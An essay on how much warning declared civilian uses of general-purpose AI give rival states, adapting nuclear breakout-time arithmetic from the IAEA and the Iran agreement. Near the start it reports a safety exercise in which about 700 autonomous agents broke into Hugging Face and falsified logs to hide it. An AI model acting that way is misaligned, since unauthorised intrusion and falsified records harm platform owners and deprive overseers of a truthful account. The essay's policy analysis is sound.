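# How much warning declared civilian uses of general-purpose AI give rivals

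## Declared civilian uses and the warning they are meant to give

A state can try to reassure its rivals by telling them what it uses its advanced AI models for. Suppose a government declares that hospitals use its most capable model to summarise patient records and software firms use it to write and check code. A rival government may believe this and still ask how soon the same model could be used to plan cyberattacks. The rival can watch and wait if the switch would take a year and leave visible traces. But if it would take an afternoon, the rival learns little from the declaration beyond how the model was being used that day.

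The model in this example is a general-purpose AI, meaning it can do many kinds of task although nobody built it for any one of them. Many researchers use "foundation model" to mean roughly the same thing. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Inference is running a trained model to get answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as radiology reports or satellite pictures of missile sites, to change what it does well. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a way to work through long tasks. The same weights could be used with a hospital's record search or with a program that scans networks for weak points.

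Use-based transparency means telling other states where a model is used and for what purpose, not what it can do. A model that finds faults in code for software firms already has much of the skill an attacker needs, so a state can declare the model's uses truthfully and completely without mentioning the ability that worries a rival.

The case is hypothetical, but governments have begun to look for reassurance about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the background includes a safety exercise during which nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying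 logs. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that talks could serve as a confidence-building measure. By November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as established. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he listed its business as a channel for warning of serious incidents, exchanges on how to test models before release, and keeping human judgment in command. None of these is a declaration of use. An incident channel carries news of something that has already gone wrong, whereas a rival wants a declaration of use for what it implies about the weeks ahead.

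### Reassurance and the security dilemma

Political scientists explained why states want this sort of reassurance long before AI was an issue. The standard account is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, whether or not it wishes them harm. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping. A navy of that size could also raid any coast, cut off trade and seize colonies. Germany had a coast, trade and colonies to lose, and the Germans saw the threat more clearly than the British did.

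Jervis then argued that how severe the dilemma is in a given period depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether defensive postures look different from offensive ones. The second variable matters more here. Where the postures look different, peaceful states can recognise one another. They also get advance warning of aggression, because a state has to acquire and deploy offensive weapons before it can use them. This requires that the aggressor cannot disguise what it is acquiring and that acquiring it takes a fair amount of time, which Jervis thought was almost always so. A state that can count on such warning need not keep a high level of arms in peacetime. Jervis combined the two variables in a table of four possible worlds, and he labelled the one where attack has the advantage but postures are distinguishable "Warning given". A peaceful state in that world would see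 an attack being prepared, though it could still lose the war.

Use-based transparency is an attempt to reach that cell by other means. An observer can tell a fort from heavy artillery by looking, but two copies of the same model weights, one in a hospital and one in a military headquarters, are identical, so the observer has to rely on the declaration to tell them apart.

Jervis was separating offensive from defensive arms. In *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper written at OpenAI on the military side of general-purpose models, Hickey (2024) argues that an observer has to know whether a capability is military at all before asking whether it is for attack. One of Jervis's examples comes close to this. He noted that states are more alarmed by a new railway or port if it has no commercial value, since the builder can then only want it for military reasons. This test is of little help with a general-purpose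 model, which has commercial value nearly everywhere.

Two of his reservations apply to AI with little change. First, a state's peaceful posture today does not bind its future leaders, so even a rival with perfect knowledge of present uses would have to guess at later intentions. Second, states differ in how much warning they need. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear before acting, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then. Similarly, three weeks' notice of a converted AI model might be ample for a rival with well-defended networks but useless to one without them.

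An old objection also holds that no such line exists. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga argued that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Jervis granted that no simple definition would do, but he mostly sided with the British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, who had answered that a blurred border still has clear territory on either side. That seems the right starting point for AI as well. Much work with general-purpose models is ambiguous, but some is clearly military, such as wiring a model into a missile battery.

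### Distinguishability, integration and the dead zone

Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military applications, and the line between the two is much more blurred for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe tried to use two variables to explain why states manage to control some of these technologies but not others.

The first variable, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. The four attributes used to judge it are the technology's physical characteristics, how a state develops it, how the state deploys it, and how quickly it can be converted from civilian to military use. Conversion speed is the one that bears directly on warning, because a slow conversion gives other states a chance to notice the new capability before it becomes operational.

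Integration, the other variable, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It determines how much a state reveals by letting inspectors in. Inspectors examining a technology with few uses learn about those uses, but when the technology is used widely, they also learn trade secrets and military weaknesses unrelated to the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 armament technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, as high or low on each variable. Some technologies changed over time, so there were 29 episodes in all. Long-range rockets show how much deployment can matter. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were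 in hardened silos, while the space rockets still left from large, well-known launch centres. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the two uses having come to look different, and little to better spy satellites.

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with one to wreck it, and by the 1970s satellites served many military and commercial purposes at once. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions had the capability anyway, and that inspections close enough to help would disclose too much. Space technology was in the "dead zone", where detecting a violation takes so much access that it reveals more than states will accept. The paper places five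 episodes there: cyber weapons, drones after 2006, motor vehicles, space technology after 1970 and biotechnology after 1953. The only agreement among the five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. Nuclear technology is outside the dead zone because it has few uses, even though enriching uranium for a power station looks much like enriching it for a bomb. Inspectors in an enrichment plant learn next to nothing about the host's tanks or aircraft, so states could accept them.

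AI is not among the technologies they coded, but they place it in the dead zone in their conclusion. They argue that any sign of military use would be hidden in a system's code, and that states would refuse to open code that so much else depends on. The forecast is plausible, but the 29 episodes do not test it. They left out technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They add that most of the excluded technologies would have scored as indistinguishable and highly integrated, with no agreements limiting them, but they do not count this as support for their argument because states had little to gain from limits in those cases. Their subject is also agreements to restrict arms. A declaration of use restricts nothing, so a state gives up less by making one, but a rival that wanted to check the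 declaration would face the same problem of getting access to the code.

### The short-warning argument

Conversion speed is one attribute among four for Vaynman and Volpe. In the case against use-based transparency it does most of the work. The materials for that case are in Hickey's paper, and with two further steps it runs as follows:

1. General-purpose models switch between kinds of task at low cost. The skills overlap: long-term planning is as useful to a company as to a general staff.
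2. The low cost of switching makes conversion from civilian to military use cheap, and also quick.
3. The quicker the conversion, the harder it is for outsiders to tell civilian from military use, because they have less time in which to see a difference.
4. A declaration of use covers what a state is doing with a model at the time of the declaration.
5. Therefore a rival who accepts the declaration as true still learns little from it about next week.

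Hickey argues for the claims about generality and conversion but does not apply them to declarations, so the last two steps extend his view. His evidence is mostly examples of how developers could adapt a diagnostic model to battlefield triage, a customer-service model to intelligence analysis, and a commercial delivery-planning model to military supply. Fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training, so a model's abilities can change at relatively little expense.

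He does not treat every part of an AI system as equally ambiguous, however. He goes through the layers and rates each for distinguishability.

| Layer | Distinguishability | Hickey's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, including weights | Very low | Developers keep the details secret, and weights fit in fairly small files that are easy to move unnoticed |
| Data | Low | Training data is broad; fine-tuning data would give more away to an inspector who could see it |
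| Computing power | Low to medium | Chips have many civilian uses, though large training runs draw power and give off heat that others can observe |
| Software | Medium | Much depends on who the user is; monitoring by the provider helps |
| Information environment | Medium | Models make false information cheaper to produce, and also make analysis cheaper |
| Weapons hardware | High | Hardware is specialised, and others can watch its testing and deployment |

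These are one author's judgments, based on argument rather than measurement. They concern how easily an outsider can tell two uses apart, which is related to but distinct from how long a conversion takes. For example, a state might take months to convert a system without outsiders seeing any of it.

Hickey also argues that the inputs to a model are both the hardest layer to read and the least threatening militarily. This somewhat weakens the short-warning argument, because the ambiguity is greatest when a state still has the most left to do. At the other end, hardware can reassure a rival through its limitations. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to deploy the Aegis missile-defence system, which would have been of little use against Russian missiles. Hickey worries that more general software could erode this kind of reassurance, since a model able to predict the path of a medium-range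 missile might manage a longer-range one too. But he allows that longer-distance attacks with Aegis would probably require hardware changes.

None of this gives much warning of a cyberattack, the use in the opening example. A cyberattack needs no weapons hardware, and as Hickey observes, the attacker can often keep the operation covert until after the damage is done. So the rival in that example is asking about the use for which a declaration gives the least warning.

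Hickey also assessed how far civilian progress was converting into military capability. He described a hypothetical conversion rate, y/x, where an x percent improvement in civilian models raises military capability by y percent. If the rate is close to 1, civilian progress is military progress, and the two are hard to tell apart. In July 2024 he judged the rate to be low and the military integration of these models to be very limited. The models were not reliable enough for many military settings, and armed forces would have had to test them at length and train people in new ways of working. He expected these barriers to fall. This part of the paper is now dated, and the evidence on military adoption since then belongs in the discussion of how long fielding takes. His remark that the models of the day had very little capacity to do harm is also dated, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows.

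### Repurposing latency and breakout time

Hickey's list of obstacles is still useful because it shows how much "conversion" can cover. In the argument from generality, conversion means getting a model to do a new kind of task. Hickey defines it more widely, and his costs of converting civilian capability to military capability include research for the specific application, joining the model to military hardware, testing it in a military context and making it compatible with existing defence systems. Generality plainly reduces the work of getting the model to do the task, but it is much less clear that it shortens an acceptance trial or the installation of a secure network. The inference from cheap conversion to quick conversion holds only if all of this work is quick.

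It helps to give the two stretches of time separate names. Repurposing latency is the time needed to make a civilian model perform a military task in software, before it is in service anywhere. Fielding time is the time needed to put the redirected model into military service, with the data, networks, testing, users and any hardware that this takes. Breakout time, a term borrowed from nuclear policy, is the time from the decision to break out until a militarily significant capability exists. For AI it is the sum of the other two, less any period in which both kinds of work go on at once:

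breakout time = repurposing latency + fielding time − overlap

Invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose redirecting a model takes two days and fielding it then takes ninety, so breakout time is ninety-two days. If engineers cut the redirecting to two hours, breakout time falls only to about ninety days, and a rival would hardly notice the improvement. Now suppose fielding takes one day, because a military unit already has the networks, staff and target list and lacks only a better model. Breakout time is then three days at most, and the same engineering gain cuts it to little more than one.

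A rival's usable warning is shorter than the breakout time, because the rival must notice the conversion and respond within that time. The common objection that a state could turn a general-purpose model from civilian to military work within hours may well be correct, but it concerns repurposing latency. The number of days available to a government that read the declaration about hospitals and software firms depends at least as much on whether the other side already has a cyber unit waiting for the model.

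## How nuclear breakout time is calculated

The question of how much warning the misuse of a civilian technology would give comes from nuclear policy and dates from soon after the first atomic bombs. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to study how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory. Their study is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

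The consultants first looked for an inspection system that would give security, then gave up and listed what any adequate plan would have to achieve. One requirement, in the section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that Atomic Archive reproduces, was clear danger signals if a state took steps towards atomic war, early enough for other nations to act, alone or together. Breakout time is an attempt to quantify "early enough".

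Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, proposed an international authority that would own every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the reactors that make plutonium, and leave safe activities to states. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law whatever they meant to do with the ore, so other states would not have to wait for evidence of misuse. Barnard and colleagues argued that it is much easier to spot a prohibited operation than the misuse of a permitted one. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the proposal was meant to make peaceful and military activities legally distinguishable even where they were physically alike.

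Barnard and colleagues were willing to let states run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with something that spoils it for weapons. A state that diverted this fuel would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive by-products, separate out the denaturant and build weapons plants. They thought this might take two or three years and yield a small number of bombs, so they classed such reactors as safe under light supervision. They warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would shift as the technology changed. To let other states act on the warning, the proposed international authority would spread its plants around the world. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs and could respond.

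The Soviet Union rejected the American version of the plan, and no such authority was created. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states may run their own civilian nuclear programmes while inspectors check that nobody diverts the material, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had thought hopeless.

In the winter of 1976–77, Albert Wohlstetter, who had made his name at the RAND Corporation with studies of surprise attack, published "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" in *Foreign Policy* (Krepon 2009, *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation*). He argued that a state could lawfully build a plant to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel and stockpile the plutonium as fuel for later. It would then have done much of the work of making a bomb without violating anything. Inspectors could truthfully report that no material was missing, even as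 the time between a first violation and a weapon shrank. This is one form of hidden preparation, which is conversion work that a state does before others start counting its breakout time. Such work can be secret, but in Wohlstetter's example it was lawful civilian activity.

### Significant quantities and conversion times

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the treaty, their task is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. An advisory group of technical experts first proposed numbers for "timely" and "significant" in 1977. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the group proposed the numbers, and the agency accepted them, as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

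The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives quantities and conversion times. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of a state making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in processing. Conversion time is how long it takes to turn a given form of material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The timeliness goal is the target time for inspectors to detect a sudden diversion of material, and it determines how often they visit.

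| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235; 8 kg uranium-233 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in compounds, unused mixed fuel or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
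| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium); 20 tonnes of thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals in the last column come from the earlier edition of the Glossary that Cochran quotes. They applied where the IAEA had not yet concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities, and the agency could relax them for other states. The IAEA has since moved to separate plans for each state, each with its own targets.

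The times lengthen down the table because the state has more left to do. A state that starts with metal needs only to cast and machine it. Compounds must first be chemically reduced to metal, used fuel must be processed in a plant that can handle intense radiation, and low-enriched uranium must be enriched further.

The IAEA's conversion times all assume that the state has already prepared everything it can without the nuclear material. Every facility exists, and the engineers have rehearsed with substitute materials and have built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The times exclude moving the diverted material to the workshop and assembling the weapon.

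Cochran checked the shortest figure, seven to ten days, against the Hiroshima bomb. He estimated that by 14 July 1945 the Oak Ridge plant had produced only about three kilograms more uranium than went into the weapon. The last parts left Albuquerque by air on 26 July. Allowing two days to ship the metal, he concluded that Los Alamos must have made the last parts in nine days or less. He therefore accepted the figure, but found the detection goal that went with it puzzling, because inspectors who have a month to notice a diversion that takes ten days can meet the goal and still be too late. He also thought a month was far too short for diplomacy, and too short even for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the Security Council.

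Cochran also supported Wohlstetter's point with numbers. Used fuel from a power reactor is about one percent plutonium, and a reprocessing plant's accounts are normally off by 0.5 to 1 percent of the plutonium that passes through. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year separates about 800 kg of plutonium, so its yearly discrepancy is about 4 to 8 kg, or half to one significant quantity. A large commercial plant could have a discrepancy that large in about a month. Cochran concluded that a state with such a plant belongs in the "weeks" row of the table even if it declares only used fuel, because it could take separated plutonium without the inspectors noticing. The same declared material therefore gives less warning in a country with more civilian industry.

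### The enrichment sum

The range in the last row, three to twelve months, is too wide to be much use to a government worried about one country. It is wide because breakout time depends on how many enrichment machines a country has, and analysts can work out that number.

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the rest is almost all uranium-238. Power stations mostly use fuel at 3 to 5 percent, while weapon-grade uranium is above 90 percent. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas, so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts to the wall, and operators connect many machines in series because each separates only a little. The unit for the effort is the separative work unit. It takes account of how concentrated the product is and also of how thoroughly the machines have stripped the waste:

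work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The IAEA's 25 kg is the mass of uranium-235 alone, and about 27 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent contains that much. Making that uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of separative work and six tonnes of feed if the waste is 0.3 percent uranium-235. A country with uranium to spare could leave the waste at 0.4 percent, which would reduce the work to about 4,800 units but raise the feed to eight tonnes. Analysts commonly round the requirement to 5,000 units.

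The time is then a matter of division:

months = 12 × work needed / (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, did this calculation for Iran in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, shortly before negotiators finished the 2015 agreement. Iran was then running about 9,000 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges and had about 9,000 more idle. He assumed each produced one unit a year, the output of the latest IR-1 version. Breakout from natural uranium takes 5,000 units, so the 9,000 running centrifuges would need 12 × 5,000 / 9,000, or 6.7 months.

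But Iran could start from the 7.5 to 8 tonnes of hexafluoride gas it held that was already enriched to 3.5 percent, and most of the work of reaching weapon grade lies below that level. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include seven of uranium-235. If none of the seven were lost, reaching 3.5 percent would mean removing 800 of the other atoms, leaving 200 in total, and reaching 90 percent would mean removing only about 192 more. The exact formula gives roughly 2,000 units of work to go from 3.5 to 90 percent, compared with 5,000 when starting from natural uranium. One bomb requires a little over a tonne of the enriched gas, so Iran had several times what it needed.

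| Machines running | Feed | Months by the formula | Heinonen's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | Natural uranium | 6.7 | Six to seven months |
| 9,000 | 3.5 percent stock | 2.7 | Three months |
| 18,000 | Natural uranium | 3.3 | About three months |
| 18,000 | 3.5 percent stock | 1.3 | Four to six weeks |
| 6,500 | Natural uranium | 9.2 | About nine months |

The agreement with Heinonen's estimates is reassuring but not surprising, since he must have used much the same arithmetic. One of his estimates differs, however. Iran had also installed 1,000 newer IR-2m centrifuges, each rated at five units a year, and he thought that adding these to all 18,000 older ones would cut the breakout time by a third. By his own ratings, the reduction is closer to a fifth.

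### The one-year standard

The Obama administration wanted an agreement that would keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one weapon. American officials estimated that Iran was then two to three months away, in line with the second row of the table. The agreement of July 2015 limited Iran to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium, put the surplus machines into monitored storage, and capped the stock at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67 percent.

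With these figures, the formula gives 12 × 5,000 / 5,060, or 11.9 months. The permitted stock would supply about a quarter of a bomb and shorten that by nearly two months. But Iran's machines had averaged between 0.75 and one unit a year, and at the lower rate it would take almost sixteen months starting from natural uranium. "About a year" is therefore a fair description of a range of ten to sixteen months. Heinonen had calculated seven to eight months for a leaked proposal of 6,500 machines, with 500 kg of stock, and asked what parameters Washington was using. The final limits were tighter than those he had examined.

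He also said the year had to cover the time needed to detect a violation and then bring Iran back into compliance.

The formula also explains why the agreement limited research as well as the number of centrifuges. Heinonen reported estimates that Iran's most advanced designs, the IR-5 and IR-8, might be ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1. At ten times the output, 5,060 centrifuges would cut breakout time to little more than a month, so limiting the number alone would have done little. He expected the advanced designs to take at least three years to reach semi-industrial operation, which gave some warning of the change.

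Heinonen's next point, about declared uses, bears most directly on AI. Iran was to switch some centrifuges at its underground plant at Fordow to making isotopes for medicine and industry. He wrote that Iran could return them to uranium fairly easily if they separated xenon, but that contamination from separating zinc or molybdenum might interfere with producing nuclear-grade material later. Both uses would be civilian and truthfully declared, but separating zinc or molybdenum would give outsiders more warning.

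### What the figure leaves out

Breakout time in this sense ends when the material is ready. A state with 27 kg of weapon-grade uranium in gas form still has to turn it into metal, shape it and fit it into a working device. Critics object that the headline figure therefore makes a bomb sound closer than it is. Defenders reply that enrichment needs halls full of machines, whereas engineers can design and test the other parts of a bomb in ordinary workshops, so enrichment is the last stage that outsiders can expect to see. The IAEA takes a similar view in its inspection criteria, which are based on the premise that nobody can rule out that a state already has the means to turn diverted material into a weapon. In Iran's case, this is disputed. According to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters story from May 2026,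 American intelligence and the IAEA hold that Iran stopped its warhead work in 2003, but Israel and some experts believe it secretly kept the key parts going. Including the weapon-building stage in Iran's breakout time would require deciding which view is right.

The calculation also covers only the plants that inspectors know about. Heinonen called the use of secret plants "sneak-out" and considered it the hardest violation to detect. A state might build an entire hidden chain from mine to enrichment plant. Or it might make low-enriched uranium openly and carry it to a small hidden plant for the last stage, where, as the formula shows, less than half of the work remains. A hidden plant can be small. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that centrifuges able to produce 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium a year would draw less than 100 kilowatts and occupy about 500 square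 metres. They would also release very little for environmental monitors to detect, because they run under vacuum and leaks draw air in. Heinonen's examples of poor detection include the Soviet centrifuge programme, which went undetected for years despite a great intelligence effort, as well as Iraq and Libya, the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, and North Korea's centrifuge plant.

Inspectors can guard against sneak-out by monitoring more of the production chain. A hidden plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so the 2015 agreement had inspectors monitor Iran's uranium concentrate for 25 years and its production of centrifuge rotors for 20. Barnard and colleagues used the same reasoning in 1946. They thought a state might conceal any one operation, but that a programme running from the mine to the bomb took so many difficult steps that the whole effort should be impossible to hide. The later record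 suggests they were too confident, but a state that has to hide four facilities is still more likely to be caught than one that has to hide a single building. The one-year figure applied only to the declared route, and other parts of the agreement had to make the secret routes slow or risky enough that Iran would not prefer them.

Critics also object to the worst-case assumptions. The calculation assumes that technicians rearrange the machines without delay, that nothing breaks, and that a government would risk war for the material for a single untested bomb. These assumptions make the estimate too short, but the assumed amount of material needed for a bomb may make it too long. In earlier work, Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. They estimated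 that a state with little technical skill could make a bomb roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb from 16 kg of highly enriched uranium, and a highly skilled state could do so from 5 kg. Since the time is proportional to the material, using 16 kg instead of 27 would cut twelve months to about seven. The errors do not obviously cancel. Defenders can fairly say that a planner would rather have an estimate that is too short than one that is too long, and that repeating the same calculation every year shows whether a programme is getting closer to breakout, even if the estimated time is wrong. Tracking change in this way seems to me the more secure use of the figure.

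Governments also might not use the time. Heinonen estimated that if Iran made no attempt at concealment, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks, and its board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran did conceal its work, laboratory results from environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round of samples with Iran's explanations would take at least another month. He thought this would leave other governments only three or four months to act. Iran could also delay action for many months by arguing over what counted as a breach. Or it could "creep out", breaking the limits by small amounts that no government would think worth a crisis. He saw signs of this under the interim deal of 2013. Iran's stock of 3.5 percent gas should have stayed below 7.5 tonnes, but no IAEA report up to the time he wrote had shown it below that limit.

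The reply is that this is a reason to lengthen breakout time, which the agreement did. Safeguards may also work without anyone having to respond. The IAEA counts deterrence among their objectives because a state that expects early detection may never begin, though the agency concedes that nobody can really measure the effect.

### The Iranian figure since 2018

The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began exceeding successive limits in 2019 and started enriching to 60 percent in 2021. Making 27 kg of weapon-grade uranium from 60 percent material takes only about 43 kg of feed and 100 units of separative work. A thousand IR-2m centrifuges would do this in about a week, not counting the time to rearrange them. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

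Before the war of June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could produce the uranium and build a bomb in around three to six months, according to two of the sources in The Straits Times. If the uranium took a week or two of that, nearly all the rest was for building the weapon, which breakout time leaves out. By then, further improvement in Iran's centrifuges would hardly have changed the date of a first bomb, and breakout time had lost most of its value as a warning.

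In June 2025 Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. The agencies then moved their estimate to between nine months and a year, and it was broadly unchanged in May 2026, after two months of a second war. This is close to the one-year standard of 2015 but, unlike that standard, includes the time needed to build the bomb. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst of the programme, was not surprised that the estimate had barely changed, since the later American strikes had not concentrated on nuclear targets and, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material.

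By late 2026 outsiders could no longer calculate Iran's breakout time with any confidence. The IAEA's report of 13 November, as described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, put the uranium enriched to near bomb grade at 440.9 kg, enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. The agency could not verify the location or condition of this uranium, and it did not know where about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium was. It had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025 but had since gone more than a year without continuous knowledge of the stock. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* adds that Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors had never entered and whose exact location they did not know. They had planned to visit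 on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, about fifteen months after that date.

### What the sum depends on

The formula was as valid in November 2026 as in 2015, but the numbers needed to use it were no longer available. Those numbers had come from four features of the nuclear case.

A plant operator can weigh uranium and plutonium, and a kilogram moved to a secret site is missing from the declared one, whereas someone can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. Records of nuclear material never exactly match the measured amounts, as Cochran's reprocessing plant shows, but the size of the discrepancy limits how much a state can take unnoticed.

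Engineers can estimate how fast a centrifuge enriches uranium. For the IR-1, estimates ranged from 0.75 to one separative work unit a year. That range is wide by engineering standards but tolerable for diplomats, who mainly need to know whether Iran's breakout time is a month or a year.

The breakout calculation also has a physical end point, which does not depend on what a rival fears. Expert estimates of how much uranium a bomb needs differ several-fold, but below some amount a nuclear explosion is impossible.

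The fourth feature is the inspectors. They counted the machines, checked the stock and, from the mid-1990s, sampled the particles that enrichment leaves on nearby surfaces, which made it much riskier to produce weapon-grade uranium secretly in a declared plant. Even then, according to Miller, whom Cochran quotes, they could not verify a centrifuge plant's true capacity, so an operator could understate it and produce extra low-enriched uranium between visits. But they could tell other governments roughly how many machines Iran was running and how much gas it held. Nobody outside Iran has been able to do that since June 2025.

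## Choosing where the clock for AI starts and stops

An estimate for AI can borrow the structure of the nuclear calculation even where it lacks the numbers. Heinonen wanted Iran's year to cover both noticing a violation and acting on it. The same requirement, applied to a declared AI model, gives a subtraction:

warning margin = breakout time − detection delay − response time

Detection delay runs from the start of the conversion until a rival is confident it is happening. Response time is how long the rival then needs to decide and put an effective countermeasure in place. If the margin is negative, the warning comes too late, even if it is accurate.

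The closest published version for AI is *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026). He imagined two countries that agree to pause the development of more capable AI, and asked whether the leader could answer a secret advance by the follower. Unless the pause runs out first, the detection delay plus the time to restart must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. In his example, the follower needs 12 months at the start of the pause but only 8.6 months after a year of compliance, because computing power keeps growing. An alarm ten months after the breach would be in time in the first case but too late in the second. His figures are illustrative, but they show that a margin holds only for a given date, which is likely to be true of declared uses as well.

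Gan uses "breakout" to mean breaking a limit on development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term similarly when it lists breakout times among the open research questions, and suggests that they may be very short if AI systems can automate AI research. But when a state declares a civilian use, the model already exists, and a rival wants to know how soon the state could use it for military purposes.

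### Parallel steps and hidden preparation

Suppose a state decides to turn a civilian model to analysing intelligence reports, and the work has four steps. The durations are invented.

| Step | Length | Can begin | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the model | 10 days | At once | Day 0 to 10 |
| Connect it to military data | 30 days | At once | Day 0 to 30 |
| Train the analysts | 25 days | Once the model is adapted | Day 10 to 35 |
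| Test it on the military data | 20 days | Once the model is adapted and connected | Day 30 to 50 |

The four steps add up to 85 days, but the capability exists on day 50 because some of them overlap. The time it takes depends only on the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, which here is connecting the data and then testing. Adding up all four steps would overstate the rival's warning by five weeks.

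If the rival is confident by day 20 and needs 25 days to respond, its margin is 50 − 20 − 25, or five days. If the state had connected the data and trained the analysts a year earlier, as part of a routine software project with an older model, only adapting and testing would remain. Those steps take 30 days, so the margin would fall to minus 15 days. The true margin may be even lower, because connecting the data is probably the step the rival had the best chance of noticing.

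Hidden preparation has the same effect on nuclear warning. Albright estimated in *Going for the Bomb* that a crash programme could give Iran a crude weapon in six months or less. Iran could enrich the uranium and build the rest of the weapon at the same time, though final assembly has to wait for the uranium. It could therefore do the weapon work first, in secret, and divert its monitored uranium only in the last two months. It might gain a few more weeks by shutting inspectors out of a plant on the pretext of a fire or an accident. Western governments could then have less than two months' warning of a six-month programme.

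Starting the clock at the secret decision adds the months of hidden work equally to breakout time and detection delay, while starting it at the first observable step leaves them out of both. The margin is the same either way. But measuring breakout time from the decision and detection delay from the first observable step overstates the rival's warning by the length of the hidden work.

One side's preparation can also slow the other's response. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement enforced by restrictions built into AI chips. If one side had secretly worked out how to bypass the restrictions, the other might need longer to disable them on its own chips once the breach was discovered.

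### What corresponds to what

The nuclear terms have AI counterparts of very uneven quality.

| Nuclear case | Nearest equivalent for a declared AI model | Consequence for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kilograms of uranium or plutonium | Chips | A count limits how much a state can run, but not for what purpose |
| Significant quantity | None | The analyst has to choose an end point |
| Enrichment level of the declared stock | What the model can already do on the day of the declaration | Much of the work is over before the clock starts |
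| Diversion of material | Copying the weights | Nothing goes missing from the declared site |
| Output of a centrifuge | The pace at which armed forces connect, test and train | It differs between organisations, and no physical rating exists |
| Uranium particles on surfaces | None obvious | Detection has to rest on other evidence |

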